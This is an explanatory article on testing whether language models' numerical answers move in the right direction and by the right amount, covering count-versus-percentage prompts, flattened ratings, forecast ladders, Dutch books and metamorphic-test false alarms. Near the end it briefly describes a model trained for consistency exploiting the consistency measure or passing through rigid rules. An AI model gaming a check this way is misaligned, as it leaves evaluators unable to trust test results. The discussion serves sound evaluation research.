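The wording may also have contributed to the flat result. The questionnaires described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl. Someone who went by the percentage would have seen hardly any difference between the first two versions, even though the second had ten times as many deaths.

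Better data can't settle the whole dispute. As Carson points out, economic theory implies that people should not pay less to save more birds, but it doesn't specify how much more they should pay. Similarly, a tester who knows only which way a language model's answer should move has no minimum size for the change, and so needs some other standard to call the model insensitive.

### Counts and percentages

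One such standard is a second description of the same case. In *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) had language models play a game in which a player can give up one credit so that a partner receives three. The prompt stated how many people were in the study (40, 200 or 1,000) and how many had complained that the partner kept the credit in earlier rounds (1, 5 or 25). Another version of the prompt also gave the percentage, as in "25 of the 40 participants (62.5%)".

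The table shows how often two of the models gave the credit after 25 complaints, with 24 answers behind each figure:

| Model and wording | 40 people | 200 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, count only | 75% | 71% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with percentage | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek v4-flash, count only | 21% | 50% | 17% |
| DeepSeek v4-flash, with percentage | 4% | 33% | 54% |

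When the prompt gave the number of complaints but not the percentage, three of the four models that Wu and Xiao tested gave less often as complaints increased, and the fourth responded only to whether there were any complaints. Wu and Xiao detected no effect of population in any of the four. When the prompt included the percentage, both models in the table responded to population, DeepSeek gradually and Claude in a jump. DeepSeek also gave at broadly similar rates when the percentage was the same: 67% for 1 complaint among 40 people, 75% for 5 among 200 and 54% for 25 among 1,000.

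An effect may exist even if a test fails to detect it. For one of the models, the confidence interval includes a drop in the refusal rate from 50% to about 24% as the population grows from 40 to 1,000.

Someone could reasonably argue that the population shouldn't matter, because the size of the study reveals nothing about the partner's honesty. The prompt describes the third of five rounds, with one partner per round, so the partner had dealt with only two people. Twenty-five first-hand complaints were therefore impossible, and a careful model might have detected this.

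The comparison works without settling that argument. Anyone who knows the count and the population can calculate the percentage, so stating it adds no information. Whatever the right sensitivity to population is, it must be the same in both versions. A model that ignores the population in one version and depends on it in the other is wrong in at least one of them. Equivalent descriptions can therefore show that a model's answers move by the wrong amount, even when no theory gives the right amount.

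The versions have to match in everything else, and these didn't quite. The count version was milder, saying that the partner "sometimes" kept the credit. The percentage version also placed the population right beside the complaints. A third version with "25 of the 40 participants" and no percentage would show whether the percentage or the placement of the population made the difference. A tester can run the same comparison on loan applications by giving income and debt in every prompt and adding the debt-to-income ratio in half of them.

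### Ratings that flatten

Some insensitivity comes from the way a model uses the answer scale. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. To each set of ratings they fitted a curve in which the strength of the feeling is

β × xᵖ,

where x is the amount of money. Doubling the amount multiplies the rating by 2ᵖ. An exponent p of 1 therefore means that the rating doubles too, and an exponent of 0 means that it stays the same.

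When nine models rated each amount in a separate prompt, the exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37, so doubling the money raised the rating by between 1% and 29%. At the lowest exponents, the curve was nearly a step, because the models rated any gain very highly and a larger gain hardly higher. Two of the models also rated the amounts with their own earlier ratings in view, and a doubling then raised the rating by 27% to 47%. When these two models rated the whole list in one prompt, a doubling raised the rating by 83% to 97%, which is close to a straight line.

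A prompt that shows only £2 doesn't indicate that the test stops at £12, so it gives the model little basis for reserving the top of the scale for larger amounts. When the prompt lists every amount, the model can space its ratings evenly. Even spacing isn't necessarily more accurate, since people's own valuations flatten somewhat as amounts grow. However, because the model can use the list to space its ratings, sensitivity measured this way is a poor guide to how a system will behave when it rates one case at a time.

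A model that gives flat ratings may still be able to tell the amounts apart. Marks and Vollberg had the same models choose between a sure sum and a 50:50 gamble. Five of the nine took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it paid more on average, and at most 10% of the time when it paid less. A choice shows the model both options together, as a joint prompt does, which may be why the flattening had so little effect on the choices.

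### Choices that switch and stakes that should not matter

A jump can be correct when the model is choosing between a gamble and a sure payment. A 10% chance of 100 dollars is worth 10 dollars on average, so a player who wants the highest average winnings should gamble if the sure payment is 9 dollars and decline if it is 11. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that when Qwen3-4B, a small model, reasoned before answering, its choices switched sharply around the point where the two options had equal expected value.

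To measure the steepness, Tak and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the share of gambles,

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(τΔ + b)),

where Δ is the expected value of the gamble minus the sure amount, b moves the curve sideways, and τ is the steepness. The share climbs from 10% to 90% over a distance of 4.39/τ. With τ = 1 per dollar, the switch takes $4.39; with τ = 10, it takes 44 cents.

When the prompt told the model to be fearful, it hardly ever gambled at any value tested. Its choices didn't move in the wrong direction, but they hardly changed, and even a timid person would accept a good enough bet. The researchers also induced fear by altering the model's internal activity. This made the model more cautious, but its choices still depended on the size of the prize.

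A logistic curve fitted to the answers can only rise or only fall, and the same is true of the power curve that Marks and Vollberg used. Neither can show a dip in the middle, so the tester needs the raw answers to check their order.

Averages can hide movement as well. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) had five models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, with all the penalties multiplied by one of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. As explained earlier, standard theory predicts that this scaling won't change how the models play, and if their play does change, a tester cannot require it to move in a particular direction.

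| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | 24 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | 64 |
| Average of all five | – | – | 15 |

The average across the five models moves less than three of them do, because their movements partly cancel. In six of the ten possible pairs, cooperation tended to rise in one model where it fell in the other.

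Even Claude's modest range is misleading, because it averages over two instructions. Han and colleagues told half of the players "You are cooperative" and the other half "You are selfish". When no penalty was above 1, Claude cooperated 22 points less often under the cooperative instruction than under the selfish one. At larger scales, it cooperated 21 points more often. Since the average barely changed, cooperation must have risen by roughly 20 points under the cooperative instruction and fallen by about as much under the selfish one. A tester should check each model and prompt version separately before calling a model insensitive.

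### When a flat line or a jump is correct

A flat response is correct not only under payoff scaling but also when some other fact already determines the answer. If a lender refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, a bankrupt applicant's income should make no difference. Answers near the end of the scale also have little room to move. For example, a patient whose urgency is already rated 98 can't be rated much higher. The tester should leave such base cases out when measuring insensitivity.

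For the remaining cases, an expert can decide before the test on the smallest acceptable change in the answer. In the triage test, for example, a clinician might require urgency to differ by at least 15 points between 16 and 28 breaths a minute.

A jump is correct where a law or rule sets a limit. If the voting age is 18, the answer to "May this person vote?" should be no at 17 and yes at 18, and a model whose answers drift from no to yes between 15 and 21 is making a mistake. A yes-or-no format can also force a jump when the model's estimate changes smoothly, so the tester should also ask for a probability if the question has one.

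To find out whether a jump comes from a rule, the tester can move the rule. Suppose the prompt says that the lender rejects applicants whose debt payments exceed a certain share of income, and the applicant earns 4,000 dollars a month:

| Monthly debt payments | Share of income | Correct answer with a 40% limit | Correct answer with a 30% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | 27.5% | Accept | Accept |
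| $1,300 | 32.5% | Accept | Reject |
| $1,500 | 37.5% | Accept | Reject |
| $1,700 | 42.5% | Reject | Reject |

A model that applies the rule will switch answers between $1,500 and $1,700 in the first case and between $1,100 and $1,300 in the second. If the switch happens at the same place in both cases, the model is probably using a limit learned elsewhere. If the switch moves with the limit only when the prompt also gives the percentages, the model can apply the rule but isn't doing the division, as with the players who ignored the population until they saw a share.

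If the ratings change less than expected across the sweep, the tester can put the patients with the lowest and highest values into one prompt and ask which is more urgent. If the model picks the wrong one, it either lacks the medical knowledge or has overlooked the number. If it picks the right one, it can tell the patients apart, but its separate ratings don't reflect the difference. A hospital could then have the model compare patients directly, or add a few reference patients with agreed ratings to every prompt and rerun the sweep to see whether the ratings spread out.

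## What a violation shows about reliability

Someone who reads that a model violated monotonicity usually wants to know whether to trust the model. The argument from a violation to distrust has four steps:

1. The true answers are in the expected order.
2. The model's answers are not.
3. Therefore, at least one of the model's answers is wrong.
4. Therefore, we should trust the model less on questions of this kind.

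The first two statements logically imply that an answer is wrong, but the claim about trust also requires evidence about how these errors relate to other errors.

### The smallest possible error

Consider again the Donbass forecasts that Filbry and colleagues collected from Gemini 2.5 Pro in separate conversations, 60% for Russian control of at least 70% of the region and 80% for at least 75%. Let x = 0.60 and y = 0.80 be these answers, and let a and b be the true probabilities. Control of 75% implies control of 70%, so a ≥ b. The answers are reversed by a gap of g = y − x = 0.20, and the two errors add up to at least that much:

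|a − x| + |y − b| ≥ (a − x) + (y − b) = g + (a − b) ≥ g.

If the errors add up to at least 20 percentage points, at least one answer is off by g/2, or 10 points, or more. The larger error can be exactly 10 points, as it is when both true probabilities are 70%. If one answer is exactly right, the other is off by at least 20 points.

For a longer ladder, g is the largest reversal between any two answers, adjacent or not. The bound on the largest error is still g/2, because moving each answer by at most g/2 is always enough to put the ladder in order.

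As in the election example, the bound doesn't show which answer is wrong, and both may be. The other answers in the ladder can help identify the error. If the model had also given 62% for a threshold of 65% and 57% for a threshold of 80%, the answer of 80% would stand out. But the other answers could still share a mistake that this one avoids.

A Dutch book again shows that the pair is faulty without assuming that a true probability exists. Each ticket pays 1 dollar if its event happens. An opponent sells the model the ticket on "at least 75%" for 80 cents and buys the ticket on "at least 70%" from it for 60 cents:

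| Share of Donbass under Russian control | Model's result on the ticket it bought | Model's result on the ticket it sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | +$0.20 | −$0.40 | −$0.20 |
| At least 70% but less than 75% | −$0.80 | −$0.40 | −$1.20 |
| Less than 70% | −$0.80 | +$0.60 | −$0.20 |

The model loses in all three rows. Answering 70% to both questions would also have lowered its total squared error, by 0.02, 0.22 and 0.02 respectively.

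Filbry and colleagues treat all violations as equally serious because an opponent can multiply any sure loss by raising the stakes. Paleka and colleagues disagree, arguing that an election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next is not completely flawed. The half-gap bound supports their view, since a one-point reversal proves only that at least one answer is off by half a point or more. Raising the stakes increases the money lost to that error without making the forecast less accurate.

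### When the test is at fault

The bound holds only if the true answers are in the expected order. In the Donbass ladder they are, as long as "control" means the same thing in both conversations. If the model relied on a different map of the front in each conversation, both answers could be correct according to their maps. Naming the map in the template removes this doubt.

Tests with less exact rules produce many false alarms. In the large study of language tasks mentioned earlier, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), about 62% of the hand-checked violations were real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), a shorter paper about the testing software, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the task and the rule. The researchers sampled equally from every combination of model, task and rule, so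 rules that rarely failed counted as much as rules that failed constantly, and the 62% is not the share of real faults among all the violations found.

*LLMORPH*, Terragni's column and the original study's introduction report that the researchers checked 937 violations, but the study's method and results sections give 967. The larger number is very probably right. The researchers aimed to draw three violations from each of 324 combinations, for a maximum of 972. A combination could fall short only if it produced fewer than three violations, which is plausible only for the four rules with failure rates of 2% or less, or 12 combinations in all. For the total to be 937, nearly all 12 would need to have no violations, but two of those rules produced dozens. The difference hardly affects the 62% result, because its standard error is about 1.6 points with either count.

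The most common cause of false alarms was a change to the input that altered its meaning too much or too little. For example, a rule that adds a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, and the model could reasonably answer the garbled question differently. Other false alarms arose when the software compared the outputs. Asked how Charles I and Charles II were related, a model could correctly answer "son" one time and "successor" another, and the software would count this as a fault.

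Numerical sweeps largely avoid both problems, for the reasons given earlier. Cho and colleagues make the same point with the rule that x and −x have the same square, which cannot produce false alarms. The 62% is therefore a poor estimate for numerical sweeps. False alarms in these sweeps come mainly from wrong expected directions and faulty ladders. These errors are rare for well-audited hard constraints but can be common for soft expectations.

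Repeating a test doesn't remove these false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran every failed test nine more times. Among the hand-checked cases, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed all ten runs, as did 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad change to the input. A violation that persists is unlikely to be due to chance, but the expected direction may still be wrong.

Terragni suggests rerunning these tests whenever the model or the prompt changes and watching the failure rate, which is useful even if some failures are false alarms. A false alarm caused by the test itself will often appear both before and after the change, so a jump in the failure rate probably reflects a change in the model's behaviour.

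### From one wrong answer to less trust

A large reversal is a reason to trust Gemini less on questions about war, because such a reversal is much more likely if its errors are usually large. An error of 10 points on such a question is not shocking in itself, since every forecaster makes errors.

Suppose the true probability falls by 5 points between the two thresholds. A reversal of 20 points or more then requires the errors in the two answers to differ by at least 25 points. If a forecaster's errors are independent and normally distributed, this happens about 0.02% of the time when their standard deviation is 5 points and about 12% of the time when it is 15 points. Such a reversal is therefore nearly 600 times as likely from the less accurate forecaster.

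This ratio is too high for the Donbass pair, which comes from a list of violations that Filbry and colleagues picked as examples. Their ten ladders have 50 steps in total. In a test of that size, the more accurate forecaster would produce at least one reversal this large about 1% of the time, and the less accurate one almost always would. That makes the ratio about 100, which is still strong evidence of large errors.

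A violation can reveal only errors that differ between answers. Suppose both answers share an error c, perhaps because the model overrates the Russian army, and also have separate errors e₁ and e₂:

x = a + c + e₁,  y = b + c + e₂,  so y − x = (b − a) + (e₂ − e₁).

An error c shared by all the answers cancels out when they are compared. A model that puts every threshold 30 points too high will keep them all in order, while a model whose answers are off by only a few points in random directions may put several out of order. The test can therefore rank the first model above the second, even though its answers are less accurate.

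### Do inconsistent models forecast worse?

A chess experiment by Fluri and colleagues gives good reason to doubt their 2023 claim that reversed forecasts make "any forecasts by these models inherently untrustworthy". The engine Leela Chess Zero plays better than any human. Yet when they rotated or mirrored boards in ways that should make no difference, its evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of positions and by more than 0.75 in 0.02%. Large errors this rare are compatible with excellent play overall, but they can still matter in a game. In one position from a master-level game, the engine recommended a move that cut its own estimate of its winning chances from 68% to zero.

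Paleka and colleagues measured the relationship directly for forecasting. They tested forecasters built on eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. One set of questions came from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and the other from news articles. All the events had been decided, so the researchers could correlate each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score, for which lower is better. A positive correlation means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The table gives results for both of their measures of violation, the guaranteed betting profit and the scaled gap:

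| What the rule requires | Platforms, profit | Platforms, gap | News, profit | News, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Two wordings get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| An event is no likelier than one it implies | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| "P and Q" stays within the limits set by P and Q | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
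| "P or Q" stays within the limits set by P and Q | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| "P or Q" equals P plus "Q without P" | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| The same product rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| P equals its average over Q and not-Q | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

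None of the ten is a monotonicity check on a sweep. The closest is the rule for one event that implies another, which has the same logical form as one step of a ladder. Its correlations of 0.21 to 0.52 are moderate at best. They are also imprecise, because even with 16 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.51 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.80. The product rule's correlation of 0.92 would have an interval from about 0.78 to 0.97, so the evidence for that rule is much stronger.

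Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the relationship exists because better models tend to be better at everything. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and found correlations of 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The implication rule predicted Brier scores no better than MMLU, which contains no forecasting questions, but the product rule predicted them clearly better. A monotonicity test may therefore add little to what general benchmarks already show about forecasting accuracy.

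These correlations compare one forecaster with another. They don't show whether a model's forecasts are worse on questions where it violates a rule than on other questions, and someone deciding whether to rely on a particular answer needs to know that.

The language-task study has data on something similar, because Cho and colleagues also had the correct answers to the original, unaltered inputs. Their published shares, which are rounded, allow a comparison of how often the original answer was wrong after a pass and after a violation:

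| Task | Original answer wrong after a pass | Original answer wrong after a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a text | 24% | 25% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 28% | 32% |
| Rating sentiment | 18% | 19% |
| Naming the relation between two things | 86% | 88% |

Within each task, violations barely predict whether the original answer was wrong. One reason is that the mistake may be in the answer to the altered input, which often contained typos or extra sentences. False alarms also weaken the relationship. Numerical sweeps should reduce both problems because all their prompts are equally clean, but a violation may still not make any particular answer in the pair much less credible. A direct test for forecasts would compare a model's Brier scores on ladders with and without violations, matched for subject and difficulty.

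### Does repairing one inconsistency repair others?

If violations came from a general weakness in reasoning, fixing one kind should reduce the others. The earlier experiment in which Fluri and colleagues had the models consider each question together with its opposite is a test of this. These are the numbers of strong violations for GPT-4, including a third check:

| Check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
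| Opposite events | 19 of 175 | 5 of 175 |
| Paraphrases | 13 of 104 | 18 of 104 |
| Bayes' rule, which links two conditional probabilities | 30 of 51 | 35 of 51 |

Only the improvement on opposite events is clearly larger than chance would explain. Each increase amounts to five cases, so the instruction may not have worsened results on the other checks, but it didn't improve them. GPT-3.5-turbo had fewer strong violations on opposite events and Bayes' rule but more on paraphrases.

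Paleka and colleagues tried a more mathematical repair with GPT-4o mini. Their program generated questions related to the original, found the set of consistent forecasts that would earn the largest guaranteed profit against the model's own, and took its forecast for the original question from that set. It could also repeat the process on its own output, up to four times. The repair made the forecasts more consistent on the rules it used, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules. The trained reconciler described earlier improved accuracy, but mostly because it had access to the reasoning behind each forecast.

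Good behaviour in one situation doesn't necessarily carry over to another either, so a tester who wants to know how a model handles loans should test it on loans. Libert and colleagues combined monotonicity, stability under rewording and two other properties into a score from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical spill and 0.21 on the data-policy question. On monotonicity alone, Llama 3.3 had a perfect score on the spill but a poor one on the data-policy question.

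### Why the answers conflict

The cause of a violation affects how common similar violations are likely to be and how to fix them. The simplest explanation is random variation. Filbry and colleagues used a randomness setting of 0.7 and don't report repeating any question. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, two questions with the same average answer will produce answers in the wrong order by 20 points or more about 8% of the time. The Donbass violation could then easily be due to chance. At least one of Gemini's answers would still be wrong, but its average answers might be in the right order.

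Filbry and colleagues blame the lack of a lasting picture of the world shared between conversations, but that can't fully explain the disagreement. A model that multiplies 7 by 8 in two separate conversations will answer 56 both times without remembering anything. The separation explains why nothing corrects a disagreement, but something else must cause it. For example, the model might assume that Russia holds 72% of Donbass in one conversation and 78% in the other.

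The wording of a question may also push the answer up or down, and the threshold can act as a hint. Gemma 4 31B reversed the same two Donbass questions, giving 70% and 80%, which suggests that something in the questions contributed to the reversal. This evidence is weak because both pairs come from the same list of chosen examples.

Finally, the model may have no stable judgement behind its answers. Libert and colleagues suggest that when an agent's decisions changed with the wording, either the model has an underlying policy that the wording distorts, or it has no policy beyond its response to each wording. They note that their data fit both explanations.

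Different experiments can separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Ask each question 25 times and compare the averages | The reversal disappears |
| Different assumptions in each conversation | Put the same current facts in every prompt, but no earlier answers | Repeated answers vary less and reversals become rarer |
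| Sensitivity to wording | Rewrite both questions in the same ten ways, with repeats | The averages are reversed under some wordings and in order under others |
| No stable judgement | Ask for a probability, a bet and a practical decision about the same event, with many wordings of each | Each kind of answer has a steady average, but the averages contradict one another |

The average of any large set of answers changes less and less as the set grows, even if the answers have nothing in common, so a steady average over many wordings is not enough to show that the model has a stable judgement. The evidence is stronger if the average probability also predicts which bets the model accepts and what it decides.

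A violation can have more than one cause in the same model. For instance, a threshold may slightly bias the answer, with random variation causing the rest of the reversal. Averaging over repeated runs will then shrink the reversal but not remove it.

Libert and colleagues argue that if there is no underlying policy, training a model's outputs cannot solve the problem even in principle, and developers can only restrict how they deploy the model. That seems too strong, because training changes how a model responds to different wordings and so might create a stable policy where none existed. Running the experiments in the table before and after training could show whether it does.

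### What a pass shows

A pass shows that the tested answers are in order. If a model passes 100 randomly chosen ladders, the failure rate for ladders of that kind is probably below 3%. That estimate applies only to the template, thresholds and way of asking that the tester used. Fluri and colleagues say of their own checks that finding no errors doesn't mean there are none.

Longer ladders are harder to pass by luck. Two different numbers in random order have a 1 in 2 chance of being correctly ordered, while six have a 1 in 720 chance. So a model that passes a six-step ladder in separate conversations, with clearly different answers, has almost certainly responded to the threshold. But it may have used a crude rule, such as subtracting 10 points whenever the threshold rises, and its answers may all share the same large error.

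A pass also becomes less informative when developers train models to pass. Suppose good forecasters pass 95% of ladders and poor ones pass 50%. A pass then multiplies the odds that a forecaster is good by 0.95/0.50 = 1.9, and a failure divides them by 10. If developers train both kinds on ladders until the good ones pass 99% and the poor ones 98%, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.01, and a failure halves them. The training makes the poor forecasters more consistent, which helps anyone who compares their answers across thresholds, but the test is then of little use for telling them from the good ones.

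Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency could exploit the consistency measure, and they suggest having a second AI system search for checks that the model is likely to fail. Such exploitation is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Libert and colleagues advise against using their score as a training reward, because a model might raise it by following rigid rules instead of responding to the situation.

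Developers who train on ladders should keep some kinds of check out of the training. The product rule is a good candidate because it had the strongest relationship with accuracy, and a model can't satisfy it just by putting numbers in order. Developers should also score the model on questions whose outcomes are known, since this will reveal a bias shared by all the answers even if every ladder is in order.
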